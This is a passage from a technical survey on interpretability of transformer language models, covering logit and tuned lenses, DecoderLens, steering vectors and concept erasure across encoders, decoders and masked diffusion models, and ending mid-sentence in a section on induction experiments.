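Suppose the vocabulary has three words, with output vectors (1, 1) for "Dublin", (1, −1) for "London" and (−1, 0) for "green". At the end of "The capital of Ireland is", the hidden state is (1, −0.5) after a middle layer, and the later layers add (1, 2). Leaving out the normalisation, the scores and probabilities are:

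| Hidden state | Dublin | London | green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer: (1, −0.5) | 0.5 (25%) | 1.5 (69%) | −1 (6%) |
| Final layer: (2, 1.5) | 3.5 (95%) | 0.5 (5%) | −2 (under 1%) |

The middle layer already favours a capital city, but the wrong one. GPT-2's middle layers often produce plausible but wrong guesses like this. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top guess was "oreceptor" in earlier layers and became "oregressive" only in later ones.

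The lens can miss information that the model has. One test text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma" and stopped before the second "plasma". The word became the top guess only in the last few layers, so GPT-2 must have carried it through the earlier layers in a form the lens didn't show.

### Why the tuned lens was needed

A model's middle layers need not use the coordinates that the output matrix is trained to decode. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens worked poorly on several decoders newer than GPT-2. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, it favoured some tokens so heavily that its average prediction differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs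 of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by 0.0068 bits.

The Dublin example shows how such a bias can arise. If the later layers added (1, 2) whatever the prompt, the middle layer would already settle the answer, yet the logit lens would still give "London". The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned vector $b_\ell$, and for changes of coordinates with a learned matrix $A_\ell$:

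$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Belrose and colleagues trained $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to match the model's own final probabilities rather than the correct next token, which makes the lens less likely to learn information that the model lacks. The trained lens was much less biased. Erasing the directions that most affected the lens also tended to change the model's output disproportionately, so the lens relies on features that the model uses. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) extends the method to recurrent networks.

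### BERT's extra output layer

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, point out that GPT-2's output step is a single matrix, whereas BERT and RoBERTa put a nonlinear layer before theirs. In BERT, the scores at a position are

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(\mathrm{gelu}(hW + b)\big)\, E + c,$$

where $E$ is the vocabulary matrix. Multiplying a hidden state by $E$ alone skips a step that BERT always applies.

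Dar and colleagues project a model's weights into the vocabulary as well as its hidden states. Projecting the weights requires no input text. If $v$ is the vector that a feed-forward unit adds, $vE$ shows which tokens the unit promotes. For an attention head with matrix $W_{VO}$, the product $E^\top W_{VO} E$ has an entry for every pair of tokens, showing which tokens become more likely when the head attends to a given token. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on film reviews and projected the changes in its weights, they found words that express opinions of films.

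The mathematics behind the projection requires a linear output step, which BERT lacks, but one application worked on BERT anyway. Projecting the weights of two BERT models, trained from different random seeds, into their shared vocabulary showed that each layer of one matched the same layer of the other. This comparison needs the vocabulary only as a common coordinate system, so the match doesn't show that the projected words describe what BERT is about to predict.

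A more direct test comes from Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, who ran nearly the same experiment on a 48-layer GPT-2 and a 24-layer BERT. For BERT, they read the hidden state at a mask token and used the whole output step, including the nonlinear layer. They compared two readings: one used the middle-layer state unchanged, and the other first applied a matrix $A$, fitted on 9,000 sentences to minimise

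$$\sum \lVert A h_\ell - h_L \rVert^2,$$

where $h_L$ is the final state at the same position.

In BERT's first ten layers, the top token decoded from the unchanged hidden state was almost never among the model's ten most likely final tokens. When the fitted matrix was applied before decoding, the top token was among the model's one, five or ten most likely final tokens in 8% to 52% of cases, depending on the layer and the cut-off. For "aldridge had shoulder surgery in ___", the layer 12 hidden state gave "cyclist" without the matrix and "2009" with it, while BERT's final answer was "september".

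The main obstacle in BERT seems to be that its coordinates change from layer to layer. Its nonlinear layer matters less, since Yom Din and colleagues included it and reading the hidden states unchanged still failed. BERT normalises its hidden states after each block, so they aren't a simple running sum. Belrose and colleagues designed their lens mainly for models that normalise before each block. The fitted matrix also improved the top guess for GPT-2 by more than 20 percentage points at every layer up to the 44th, so the two models differ in degree.

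Some early success may come from guessing common words. At layer 4, the fitted guesses for the surgery sentence included "time", "it" and "her". The later shift to a year and then a month still resembles what the logit lens shows in GPT-2.

### Mask tokens in diffusion models

A masked diffusion model also predicts a word at each mask token, so these tokens are a natural place to apply the lens. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, applied it to four diffusion models at every layer and generation step, and measured how often its reading matched the token finally generated.

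The plain logit lens failed on MDLM, a 124-million-parameter model. MDLM's output step adjusts to the share of text still masked, and without that adjustment the lens never matched more than about 8% of tokens. With the full output step, agreement reached 87%. The plain lens worked on LLaDA and Dream, although Dream needed a shift of one position because it was converted from an autoregressive model.

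Zhou and colleagues found that predictions formed gradually across MDLM's layers but appeared abruptly late in the larger models, around layer 22 of 28 in Dream and layer 26 of 32 in LLaDA. They connect this difference with model size, but they compared only two small models and two large ones, so differences in design or training could explain it equally well.

Their overall agreement figures also include visible tokens, which are easy to match. In MDLM's last layer at the final step, agreement was 87% overall but 53% at tokens that were still masked. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) avoids this problem in protein models by training and scoring its tuned lenses only on masked tokens. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) separates masked from visible positions, and also finds that early layers predict little while late layers predict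 much better.

Intermediate-layer readings contain information that the final output lacks. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, masked digits in worked arithmetic problems and counted how many of the last layers agreed on each answer. Among predictions that Dream gave a final probability between 0.6 and 0.9, the error rate was 2% to 7% when at least the last nine layers agreed. It was 14% to 46% when only the last two agreed, rising with the amount of probability the token had lost before the output.

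He and colleagues used this agreement, along with the uncertainty of earlier masked tokens, to decide which tokens LLaDA and Dream should fill in together. Generation became two to six times as fast as with the default settings, and accuracy rose slightly on all eight combinations of model and task.

### Using the decoder to read the encoder

T5's encoder presents a different problem because it has no vocabulary output at all. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, therefore used the decoder itself as the lens. For an input $w$ and encoder layer $i$,

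$$\mathrm{DecoderLens}(w, i) = \mathrm{Dec}\big(f(\mathrm{Enc}(w)_i)\big),$$

where $f$ is the encoder's final normalisation. The decoder then writes a complete answer as though the encoder had ended at layer $i$. This requires no training.

They tried it on capital cities, logic, translation and speech:

| Model | Encoder layers | What middle layers can support | What depends on the last layers |
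|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (question answering) | 24 | Capitals of countries written with a capital letter | Capitals of countries written in lower case |
| Small logic model | 6 | Simple "and" formulas | Nested "exclusive or" formulas |
| NLLB-600M (translation) | 12 | Translation between English and French, Italian or Dutch | Translation into Xhosa and Zulu |
| Whisper medium (speech) | 24 | Most of a transcription | Translation of speech into English |

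Flan-T5 answered questions about the capitals of 193 countries. With normal capitalisation, all three model sizes answered more accurately from a middle encoder layer than from the last, but with country names in lower case, the last layer was best. Langedijk and colleagues suggest this is because the tokenizer splits 188 of the lower-case names into several pieces, compared with 87 of the capitalised ones, and the encoder has to combine the pieces first.

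The logic model, trained from scratch, finds true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. At layer 3, it could solve formulas that join variables only with "and". For "not $d$ exclusive-or not $a$", layer 3 made both variables false, as if each "not" could be handled separately. The formula requires exactly one of them to be false, and layer 4 corrected the mistake. For formulas that joined two "exclusive or" parts, layer 3 gave this kind of local answer to at least one part 87% of the time.

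At layer 4, the translation model NLLB translated "shopping television channel" as a channel that was up for sale. It recovered the general meaning at layer 5 and added "shopping" at layer 7. It translated "late 2017" as only "2017" until layer 11.

### How much the reader contributes

Langedijk and colleagues conclude that encoders refine predictions layer by layer, as decoders do. But a decoder is itself a language model, sometimes with dozens of layers, and it can produce a plausible answer from very little information. When the researchers gave the logic model's decoder random noise, it still wrote variables and values in the correct format and order. About 29% of correctly formatted answers satisfy a typical formula by chance, and the first two encoder layers did no better than chance.

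Speech models show the problem most clearly. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to Whisper-large-v3 and Qwen2-Audio. It describes Qwen2-Audio as using a frozen copy of Whisper's encoder with a much larger decoder, Qwen2.5-7B.

When text was decoded from layer 26 of 32, Whisper's decoder transcribed a recording that began "Yes, I need repose" as "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". From layers 27 to 30 it often fell into repetition, and it transcribed reliably only from the last two layers. Qwen2-Audio transcribed accurately from its last five layers. From earlier layers it often produced "Kids are talking by the door". This phrase, which it had probably memorised in training, appeared for 390 of the 400 recordings.

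If the encoders are identical, the decoder determined both the layer where a correct answer appeared and the kind of error in earlier layers. In decoder language models, the result also depends on the method used to read the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21, but the tuned lens did.

However, a decoder that receives no useful information about the country won't name the right capital for most of the 193 countries. *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically* (Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that stopping Whisper-large-v2's encoder early improved transcription in five of seven languages with little or no training data. In Javanese, the character error rate fell from 41.3% at the last layer to 36.1% at layer 29, and the output contained fewer Indonesian words. The largest gain was in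 Kyrgyz, where the rate fell from 138% to 100.5%, but this is less convincing because the decoder may only have produced less nonsense text.

Decoding intermediate layers into images instead of text offers another check. In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) passed middle layers of a T5 encoder to the image generator Deep Floyd, which normally uses the last layer. Single objects appeared between layers 4 and 16, objects with a colour between 16 and 20, and pairs of coloured objects between 20 and 24. Kangaroos and other common animals were recognisable by about layer 8, while rare ones appeared mostly near the last layer. Simple content therefore becomes usable at earlier layers than complex content, even when the output is an image.

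Toker and colleagues also compared T5 with CLIP, the text model in the image generator Stable Diffusion, which is called an encoder but has a causal mask. In prompts where the second noun was the grammatical head of the first, the second noun appeared in an earlier layer than the first 52% of the time in T5, and the first appeared earlier 36% of the time. In CLIP, the figures were 28% and 55%. One might expect this if T5 can use the whole sentence at every word and CLIP can't, but the two also differ in training objective, data and image generator, and each group had only 40 prompts.

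"Predictions refined layer by layer" fairly describes a decoder's last token, and probably a mask token in BERT or LLaDA, where the loss requires a word. The loss doesn't require the hidden state at "Colombia" in T5's encoder to predict "Bogotá". The answers also didn't always improve steadily. When Langedijk and colleagues asked Flan-T5 XL for Colombia's capital, encoder layer 12 gave Bogotá, layer 16 a remark about friendly Colombians, layer 19 Buenos Aires, and layer 24 Bogotá again. The encoder's representation may become easier for the decoder to use without holding a series of draft answers. Langedijk and colleagues suggest fitting a map from each encoder layer to the last, as the tuned lens does, to show how much of the apparent refinement is only a change of coordinates.

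## Steering vectors in encoders, decoders and masked diffusion models

Reading a middle layer through the vocabulary shows what a model may be about to predict. Steering changes the hidden states to test whether the output changes too. Researchers developed steering vectors on decoders, where they can easily recognise success because the model writes different text. BERT doesn't write text, so researchers need another way to measure success. A masked diffusion model fills in its text over many steps, so they also have to decide when to add the vector.

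### The difference of means

A steering vector usually comes from two sets of prompts, a set $A$ that shows the behaviour to reduce and a set $B$ that shows the behaviour to encourage. In the standard recipe for decoders, which *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) sets out, researchers average the hidden states at one layer over each set and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{j} b_j - \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i} a_i, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

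Suppose the hidden states average (3, 1) for positive reviews and (1, 1) for negative ones. Then $v$ is (2, 0), and adding it with strength $\alpha = 2$ moves a state from (1, 4) to (5, 4). The second number stays the same because the two averages don't differ on it.

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, introduced the term "steering vector" with a narrower meaning. For each target sentence, they used gradient descent to find a vector that would make an unchanged small, 12-layer GPT-2 write exactly that sentence. Adding the vector at only the first token in layer 6 or 7 reproduced sentences almost perfectly, scoring over 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping phrases. Even when added at every token, vectors scored 34 at the input and 7 just before the output matrix. Subramani (2026), in *Harnessing the Latent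 Space*, traces the idea to earlier work on recurrent networks and notes that people now mostly steer towards a concept.

Subramani and colleagues (2022) also averaged the vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative review sentences separately, then added the difference between the two averages to the vector for a new sentence. At strengths of 0.5 and 1, "the taste is excellent!" came out unchanged. At 1.5 the model repeated that the taste was bitter, and at 2 it wrote "the taste is unpleasant."

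In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed steering vectors directly instead of searching for them. They ran a decoder on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set of hidden states from the other. With a vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt, applied at the best layer, GPT-2 XL mentioned weddings in over 90% of its completions, compared with about 2% without the vector.

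### Why strengths don't carry over

The same steering vector can be large relative to the hidden state in one model and tiny in another. Adding a vector of length 40 at right angles to a hidden state of length 100 turns the state by about 22 degrees, but a state of length 8,000 turns by only about 0.3 degrees. Most recent models normalise the hidden state before passing it to each block, which removes its length, so the 0.3-degree turn barely changes the block's input.

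Real models can differ this much because some, such as Qwen2.5 1.5B, have outlier dimensions. But the length of the hidden state can also mislead, because if most of it comes from one such dimension that barely changes between texts, the model must already be responding to much smaller differences in the other dimensions. It makes more sense to compare the steering vector with naturally occurring changes in the hidden state. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) does this by rescaling its vector to the distance between the hidden states for a correct prompt and a shuffled one.

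Other researchers control the length of the steered state. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) rescales it to the length it had before steering, then passes it to the next layer. Many tune the strength for each model. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), which steers in a transformed version of the hidden states, settled on 5 for LLaMA and 100 for Gemma, though both are decoders. Comparing BERT and Llama at a strength of 5 would therefore reveal little about which is easier to steer.

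### Steering inflection in encoders and decoders

Li and Subramani's survey includes the broadest comparison so far. To steer "jumped" towards "jumping", they added a vector based on the average hidden states for each inflection, then checked which inflection their linear probe predicted from the resulting state. They tested 1,000 words at steering strengths from 1 to 100.

In most models, both encoders and decoders, steering changed the probe's prediction 98% to 100% of the time at every layer. The exception was DeBERTa-v3-Large, where the effect dropped suddenly about 75% of the way through the network at every steering strength, even though inflection was still easy to read there. BERT showed no such drop, so the drop isn't a general property of encoders. The experiment doesn't identify its cause.

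These high success rates are less impressive than they look, because the probe that judged the steering had learned to separate the same groups of states. Let $d(h)$ be the probe's score for "-ing" minus its score for "-ed". For a linear probe, adding the difference of means changes this to

$$d(h + \lambda v) = d(h) + \lambda\,\big[d(\mu_{\text{ing}}) - d(\mu_{\text{ed}})\big].$$

The bracket is positive for any probe that works at all. If the probe gives about 1 to the right inflection and 0 to the wrong one, $d$ starts at −1 for "jumped" and the bracket is 2, so a strength of 1 already reverses the answer. This would happen even if no later layer used the information. (The formula in the paper's appendix multiplies only the average of the other inflections by $\lambda$, so higher strengths also push the state away from whatever all the words share. The objection is much the same.)

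Li and Subramani acknowledge that they measured the probe's predictions and not the model's output, so their experiment doesn't show that a steered BERT would favour "jumping" in a masked slot, that a steered Llama would continue the sentence as though the input had contained "jumping", or that either model would remain fluent.

They also conclude in their abstract that steering is less effective in layers where the hidden states collapse onto a few directions. This would make sense if outlier dimensions are much larger than the steering vector. But the claim needs better evidence, because in the appendix they describe most models as stable at every depth, and the one exception, DeBERTa, is among the models that compress gradually.

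Results are less uniform in tests on generated text. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) steered tense and aspect (the difference between "jumped" and "was jumping") in two decoders. Tense was easier to change than aspect, and both were easier to change in open-ended sentences than when the prompt contained examples to imitate.

A learned judge can also rate badly flawed output as successful. *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models* (2026) steered ESM-2, a masked model that reads proteins as strings of amino acids. Effective steering could push the model's hidden states into the same region as those of random strings, and the judge could still count the result as a success.

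### Changing BERT's choice of verb

Researchers can steer the word an encoder predicts for a masked slot. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) used sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy" and compared the probabilities BERT assigned to "is" and "are".

They first looked for directions that carry the subject's number. They trained a linear probe to tell singular from plural subjects, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until they had up to eight directions. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. If $c_j$ is the state's coordinate along direction $b_j$, the intervention is

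$$\tilde h = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j b_j.$$

A coordinate of 3 becomes 0 when $\alpha$ is 1 and −3 when $\alpha$ is 2. Hao and Linzen got their strongest results with $\alpha = 5$, which turns 3 into −12.

BERT chose the right verb 91.7% of the time before Hao and Linzen's intervention. After they changed the hidden states at every position in layer 8, it chose the wrong verb 84.6% of the time. They got similar results on 25 more BERT models trained from different random seeds. The intervention left BERT's predictions for words other than nouns and verbs intact, whereas the same change along eight random directions multiplied perplexity on those words by about 53. An earlier study, *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), changed the hidden state at masked verbs in six sizes of BERT, but according to Hao and Linzen it never moved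 accuracy by more than 35 percentage points.

The position of the change mattered as much as the direction. At layer 8, changing only the subject's hidden state lowered accuracy to 57.5%, little better than removing the information. In sentences like "The author that admires the teachers ___ happy", where "admires" also reveals that the author is singular, changing the subject's hidden state, alone or together with that of "admires", had no effect at any layer. By layer 12, BERT relied on the masked position. When Hao and Linzen found directions at that position and changed its hidden state, accuracy fell to 7.6%.

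BERT can copy the subject's grammatical number to any position in the sentence, while a decoder can copy it only to later positions. Changing the number at one position in BERT can therefore leave copies of it at others, so a fair test of steering in an encoder probably has to include changes at every position.

Masked models can also generate whole sequences by filling masks repeatedly, as protein models do. *Steering Protein Language Models* (2025) covers two masked models, ESM2 and ESM3, and one autoregressive model, ProLLaMA. In all three, the hidden states of proteins with and without a target property formed partly separate clusters, and a difference-of-means steering vector relies on this separation.

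### Where to steer an encoder-decoder

In a model like T5, a steering vector can be added inside the encoder, inside the decoder, or to the hidden states that the encoder passes to the decoder. *TextSETTR* (2020) takes the third approach. It gives T5 an extra component that condenses a text's style into one vector of 1,024 numbers, then adds that vector to each of the encoder's final hidden states.

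This has a simpler effect than it might seem. A cross-attention head in the decoder compares its query with every encoder state. Adding the same vector $v$ to all the states raises every match by the same amount, so the attention weights $a_j$ stay the same. They also sum to one, so the head's output becomes

$$\sum_j a_j (r_j + v) W_{OV} = \sum_j a_j r_j W_{OV} + v W_{OV},$$

where $r_j$ are the encoder's final states. (This assumes that the vector comes after the encoder's last normalisation.) In effect, each cross-attention head adds a constant to the decoder at every step, whatever the input text. Adding the vector to a middle layer of the encoder instead would let the remaining encoder layers react to it.

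TextSETTR trains the whole model to use its style vector, so its success doesn't show that a difference of means would steer an ordinary T5. There seem to be few tests of this on unmodified T5 or BART models.

### Removing a concept

Researchers can also remove the difference of means that a steering vector would use. A linear probe can learn nothing about a property once every class has the same average hidden state. *LEACE*, a 2023 method, equalizes the averages with a single formula instead of a series of probes.

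*LEACE* (2023) tested where BERT uses part-of-speech information by erasing it from one layer at a time and measuring the effect on word predictions. Erasure had little effect before layer 8 and hurt predictions most at layer 11. Probes read parts of speech best from much earlier layers, so the layer where a property is easiest to read isn't necessarily the one where erasing it does the most harm. This may be partly because later layers can rebuild what an early erasure removes.

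Earlier amnesic probing used INLP, which can do so much damage that the result means little. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared three methods on BERT. The table shows the percentage of masked words that BERT predicted correctly in one of the paper's tests. Without any intervention, it predicted 57.0% correctly.

| Method | After removing the property | After the random control |
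|---|---|---|
| INLP | 17.0 | 9.2 |
| Mean projection | 44.6 | 56.7 |
| LEACE | 48.2 | 56.5 |

With INLP, removing random directions hurt BERT more than removing the property, so the drop to 17.0% doesn't show that BERT needed the property. With LEACE, the random control did almost no harm, so the remaining loss of about eight points is much better evidence that it did. Hao and Linzen also used INLP, but their intervention reversed the choice of verb and left unrelated words alone, which general damage would be unlikely to do.

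The erasure formula requires only hidden states and labels, so the method also works on decoders. Roger used a similar erasure on GPT-J's truth direction. But the same erasure can test different things in the two kinds of model. The relevant part of speech at BERT's masked slot is that of the missing word, while at a decoder's last token it is that of the next word, and the current word's tag is only a clue to it. To match the BERT experiment, researchers would have to label each decoder state with the tag of the following word.

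### Steering at every denoising step

In a decoder, a token's hidden states stay fixed once the model has computed them, because no later token can affect them. A masked diffusion model recomputes every state at each step as more of the text becomes visible. A steering vector fit on complete sentences may therefore suit the last step better than the first, when nearly everything is masked.

*ILRR* (2026) deals with this with the help of a reference text that has the desired quality. At each step, it masks the reference to the same degree as the text being generated, runs the model on both, and moves the hidden states of the generated text towards those of the reference. The steering vector therefore changes from step to step.

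Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, instead steered with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that rewrites a hidden state $x$ as a combination of a few features from a large learned set:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat x = W_D f + b_D.$$

Training makes $\hat x$ close to $x$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero. Each column of $W_D$ is one feature's direction, and adding it to the hidden state strengthens that feature. A feature might respond to mentions of the Internet of Things or just to the letters "ht".

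Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 features on two diffusion models, Dream and LLaDA, and on two decoders of similar size, Qwen2.5 7B and LLaMA 3 8B. For the diffusion models, they trained one set of SAEs on masked tokens and another on visible ones. They generated 30 tokens from neutral openings such as "Once upon a time". They steered the diffusion models by adding a feature's direction at each of 30 denoising steps, at every position in Dream and at the masked positions in LLaDA.

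Their score adds the gain in the target concept to 0.3 times the relative fall in perplexity, so it penalises steering that makes the text less fluent. Both models in the table have 28 layers.

| Layer | Qwen2.5 (decoder) | Dream, SAE from masked tokens | Dream, SAE from visible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
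| 23 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that steering often works better in diffusion models, by a factor of two to ten in deep layers. That ratio means little when one of the scores is close to zero. Up to layer 14, the concept gains were about the same in Qwen2.5 and Dream, and Dream's higher scores in the first ten layers came from a smaller loss of fluency. The concept gains differed greatly only at layer 27, where they were 0.03 in Qwen2.5 and about 0.3 in Dream.

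The two models also received very different amounts of steering. If the researchers steered each new token once in Qwen2.5, they added the vector 30 times to the generated text, whereas steering 30 positions at each of 30 steps in Dream adds it 900 times. The additions don't accumulate in the hidden states, which Dream recomputes at each step, but at every step they can influence which words it fills in. Using the same range of strengths doesn't make the comparison fair either. At layer 1, LLaMA scored −2.29, which implies that perplexity rose almost ninefold, probably because the vector was too strong for that layer.

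Dream's best score, 0.38, includes an 18% fall in perplexity, which can come from more fluent text but also from repetition. Zhou and colleagues found that steering LLaDA strongly produced repetitive text with low perplexity. In *DLM-Scope*'s own examples, Dream kept repeating "lower" and "upper" limits when it had only 10 steps, but mentioned each once when it had 30.

When Wang and colleagues replaced hidden states in early layers with the SAE's reconstruction, the diffusion models sometimes predicted masked tokens better than before. This effect was weak or absent in the decoders. It appeared when the SAE used very few features and so reconstructed the states least accurately, which makes prediction loss a doubtful measure of an SAE's faithfulness in these models. SAEs trained on the base version of Dream also worked on its instruction-tuned version at all the layers tested except the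 deepest.

### When to steer

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou and colleagues ask whether steering at every step is wasteful. They trained SAEs on four diffusion models and tracked when the features for topic, sentiment and style grew during generation. In MDLM, topic features reached half their total growth 2% of the way through, and sentiment features did so at 23%. In Dream, all three attributes emerged in the last quarter, which they connect with its origins as an autoregressive model.

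They therefore steered hardest in the steps where an attribute was growing fastest. A simplified calculation shows why this could help. Let $s_t$ be how much a small push at step $t$ shifts the attribute, and let the harm to the text grow with the square of the push. If all $T$ steps are equally fragile, the best schedule makes each push proportional to $s_t$. For the same total harm, it shifts the attribute further than a constant push by a factor of

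$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{T \sum_t s_t^2}{\left(\sum_t s_t\right)^2}}.$$

With four steps and sensitivities of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the factor is $\sqrt{4 \times 10/16}$, or about 1.6. If the sensitivities are equal, the factor is 1 and scheduling brings no benefit.

The table compares this adaptive schedule with constant SAE steering and constant difference-of-means steering. Each cell gives a classifier's average confidence, in percent, that the text had the target attribute, followed by a fluency rating from 1 to 5 given by a language model.

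| Model | No steering | Difference of means | SAE, constant | SAE, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM (124 million parameters) | 34.2, 2.32 | 69.9, 1.34 | 89.5, 2.06 | 89.1, 2.15 |
| SEDD (124 million) | 33.4, 2.23 | 97.1, 2.12 | 97.7, 2.00 | 89.1, 2.17 |
| LLaDA (8 billion) | 35.1, 3.56 | 52.8, 3.41 | 95.0, 2.56 | 84.8, 2.97 |
| Dream (7 billion) | 30.8, 3.75 | 95.5, 2.96 | 99.5, 2.05 | 98.8, 2.21 |

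The adaptive schedule mainly protects quality. It gave better text in 82.2% of comparisons when Zhou and colleagues matched the two SAE schedules on control, but more control in only 46.7% when they matched them on quality. The benefit was greatest for the attributes that emerged most abruptly in MDLM, SEDD and LLaDA, as the calculation predicts. In Dream, the three attributes emerged at such similar times that the prediction was hard to test.

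Difference-of-means steering, which researchers developed on decoders, transfers unevenly to masked diffusion models. It worked well on SEDD and on Dream, where it gave much better fluency than either SAE method but slightly less control. On LLaDA it did worse than asking for the attribute in the prompt, which reached 63.6%. Dream's autoregressive origins might explain its good result, but not SEDD's. The same method ruined the text of MDLM, which has the same architecture and training data as SEDD but a different training loss. How well a steering vector works can therefore depend on the training loss, even when two models attend in the same way.

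Zhou and colleagues didn't test any decoders, so their results don't show that timing matters more in diffusion models. Timing can matter in decoders too. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* proposes steering decoders strongly at the start of an answer and then gradually less, so that the vector starts the model on a line of reasoning without disrupting the later steps. Early steering affects the first words of a decoder's answer, but it can affect words anywhere in a diffusion model's text.

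## Experiments that train matched models

A difference between released models could often come from their size, training text or fine-tuning rather than their architecture. Researchers can rule out these explanations by training matched models, which have the same layers, text, tokenizer and training settings and differ only in the objective or the attention. They repeat the training from several random seeds to see how much the results vary by chance. Because training is expensive, most matched models are far smaller than Llama 3.1 8B.

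A standard encoder differs from a standard decoder in both attention and training objective, so training a matched pair usually doesn't show which of these caused a difference between the models. To separate the two causes, researchers need a third model or an argument about what each design allows.

### Word identity under three objectives

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained three six-layer models with the same architecture, text and starting weights. One learned to predict the next token, one learned to restore masked tokens, and the third was the encoder of a translation system. The translation encoder attends in both directions, like the masked model, but doesn't predict words itself. A separate decoder uses its final hidden states to write the translation. If the masked model and the translation encoder behave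 differently, attention direction can't be the reason. (The match isn't perfect, because the masked model trained for a million steps and the others until they converged.)

To measure how much a hidden state reveals about the token at its own position, the researchers gathered 5 million hidden states for the 1,000 most frequent tokens at each layer. They grouped each layer's states into 10,000 clusters of similar vectors and estimated the mutual information between a state's token $T$ and its cluster $C$:

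$$I(T;C) = \sum_{t,c} p(t,c)\, \log_2 \frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}.$$

Suppose the text contains only the tokens "is" and "was", in equal numbers. If each cluster contains only "is" or only "was", the cluster determines the token, and the mutual information between them is 1 bit. If every cluster contains equal numbers of both, the mutual information is 0.

Information about the current token fell steadily from layer to layer in the autoregressive model, and much less sharply in the translation encoder. In the masked model it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call these two phases context encoding and token reconstruction. They found the same curves when they checked how often a state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. The findings held for two language pairs, several amounts of data and different random seeds.

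The steady fall in the autoregressive model is expected from the next-token loss. It is better evidence than the survey by Li and Subramani could provide, because the models here have the same size and training data. The recovery must come from the masked objective, since the translation encoder attends in the same way but shows no recovery.

Voita and colleagues took this measurement on ordinary text, so the masked model rebuilds words that were never hidden. The likely reason is that BERT-style training leaves a word visible at some of the positions it scores, and the input doesn't mark those positions. If so, a masked diffusion model need not rebuild visible tokens, because its loss excludes all of them.

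BERT-Base doesn't clearly show the recovery, since Li and Subramani found word identity hardest to decode from its last layer. Their probe predicted dictionary forms, many of them rare, whereas the matched experiment used frequent tokens and measured which states lie close together. Either difference could affect the results, as could BERT's greater depth.

The autoregressive and masked models are more alike when the measurement separates the token a model reads from the token it must produce. Voita and colleagues separated the two in the masked model by using positions where a random token had replaced the original. In both models, information about the input token decreased through the layers while information about the output token increased. This pattern transfers when input is compared with output, but not when one layer is compared with another.

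The autoregressive model also handled grammar in two phases. The researchers used tags that record what a word combines with on its left and right. Information about the left part of the tag built up first, then faded as information about the right part formed.

Voita and colleagues blocked attention to one token at a time and measured how much the other hidden states changed. Rare words had an extreme influence at every layer of the autoregressive model and in the first layer of the translation encoder, but not in the masked model's lower layers. They suspected that the masked model had learned not to rely too much on single words because some of its input was missing or wrong. When they retrained the other two models with 10% of the input tokens replaced at random, the extreme influence disappeared, so the difference came from neither attention nor the choice of which token to predict.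 Without the retraining, the difference could easily have been mistaken for an effect of left-to-right prediction.

### Induction with both neighbours visible

Induction is a good test of mechanism transfer because researchers know in some detail how decoders do it. To continue "Ada Lovelace met Babbage before Ada", a decoder's induction head uses the final "Ada" to search the earlier text. A masked model filling the gap in "Ada Lovelace met Babbage before Ada ___ met Byron" can't begin the search in the same way, because the state at the gap starts as the mask token's vector, which is the same at every gap and contains no word to search for.

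In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained small autoregressive and masked diffusion models to find out what masked models do instead. The models had one, two or three layers, with 16 attention heads per layer and no feed-forward blocks, which makes each component's contribution easier to trace. Both kinds used the same web text, training settings and vocabulary, except that the diffusion models also had a mask token. They trained three seeds for each kind and depth.

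The test text was a string of 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 again. Knowledge of English is no help here, so a model can do well only by copying. The induction score is the average gain in log-probability from the repetition:

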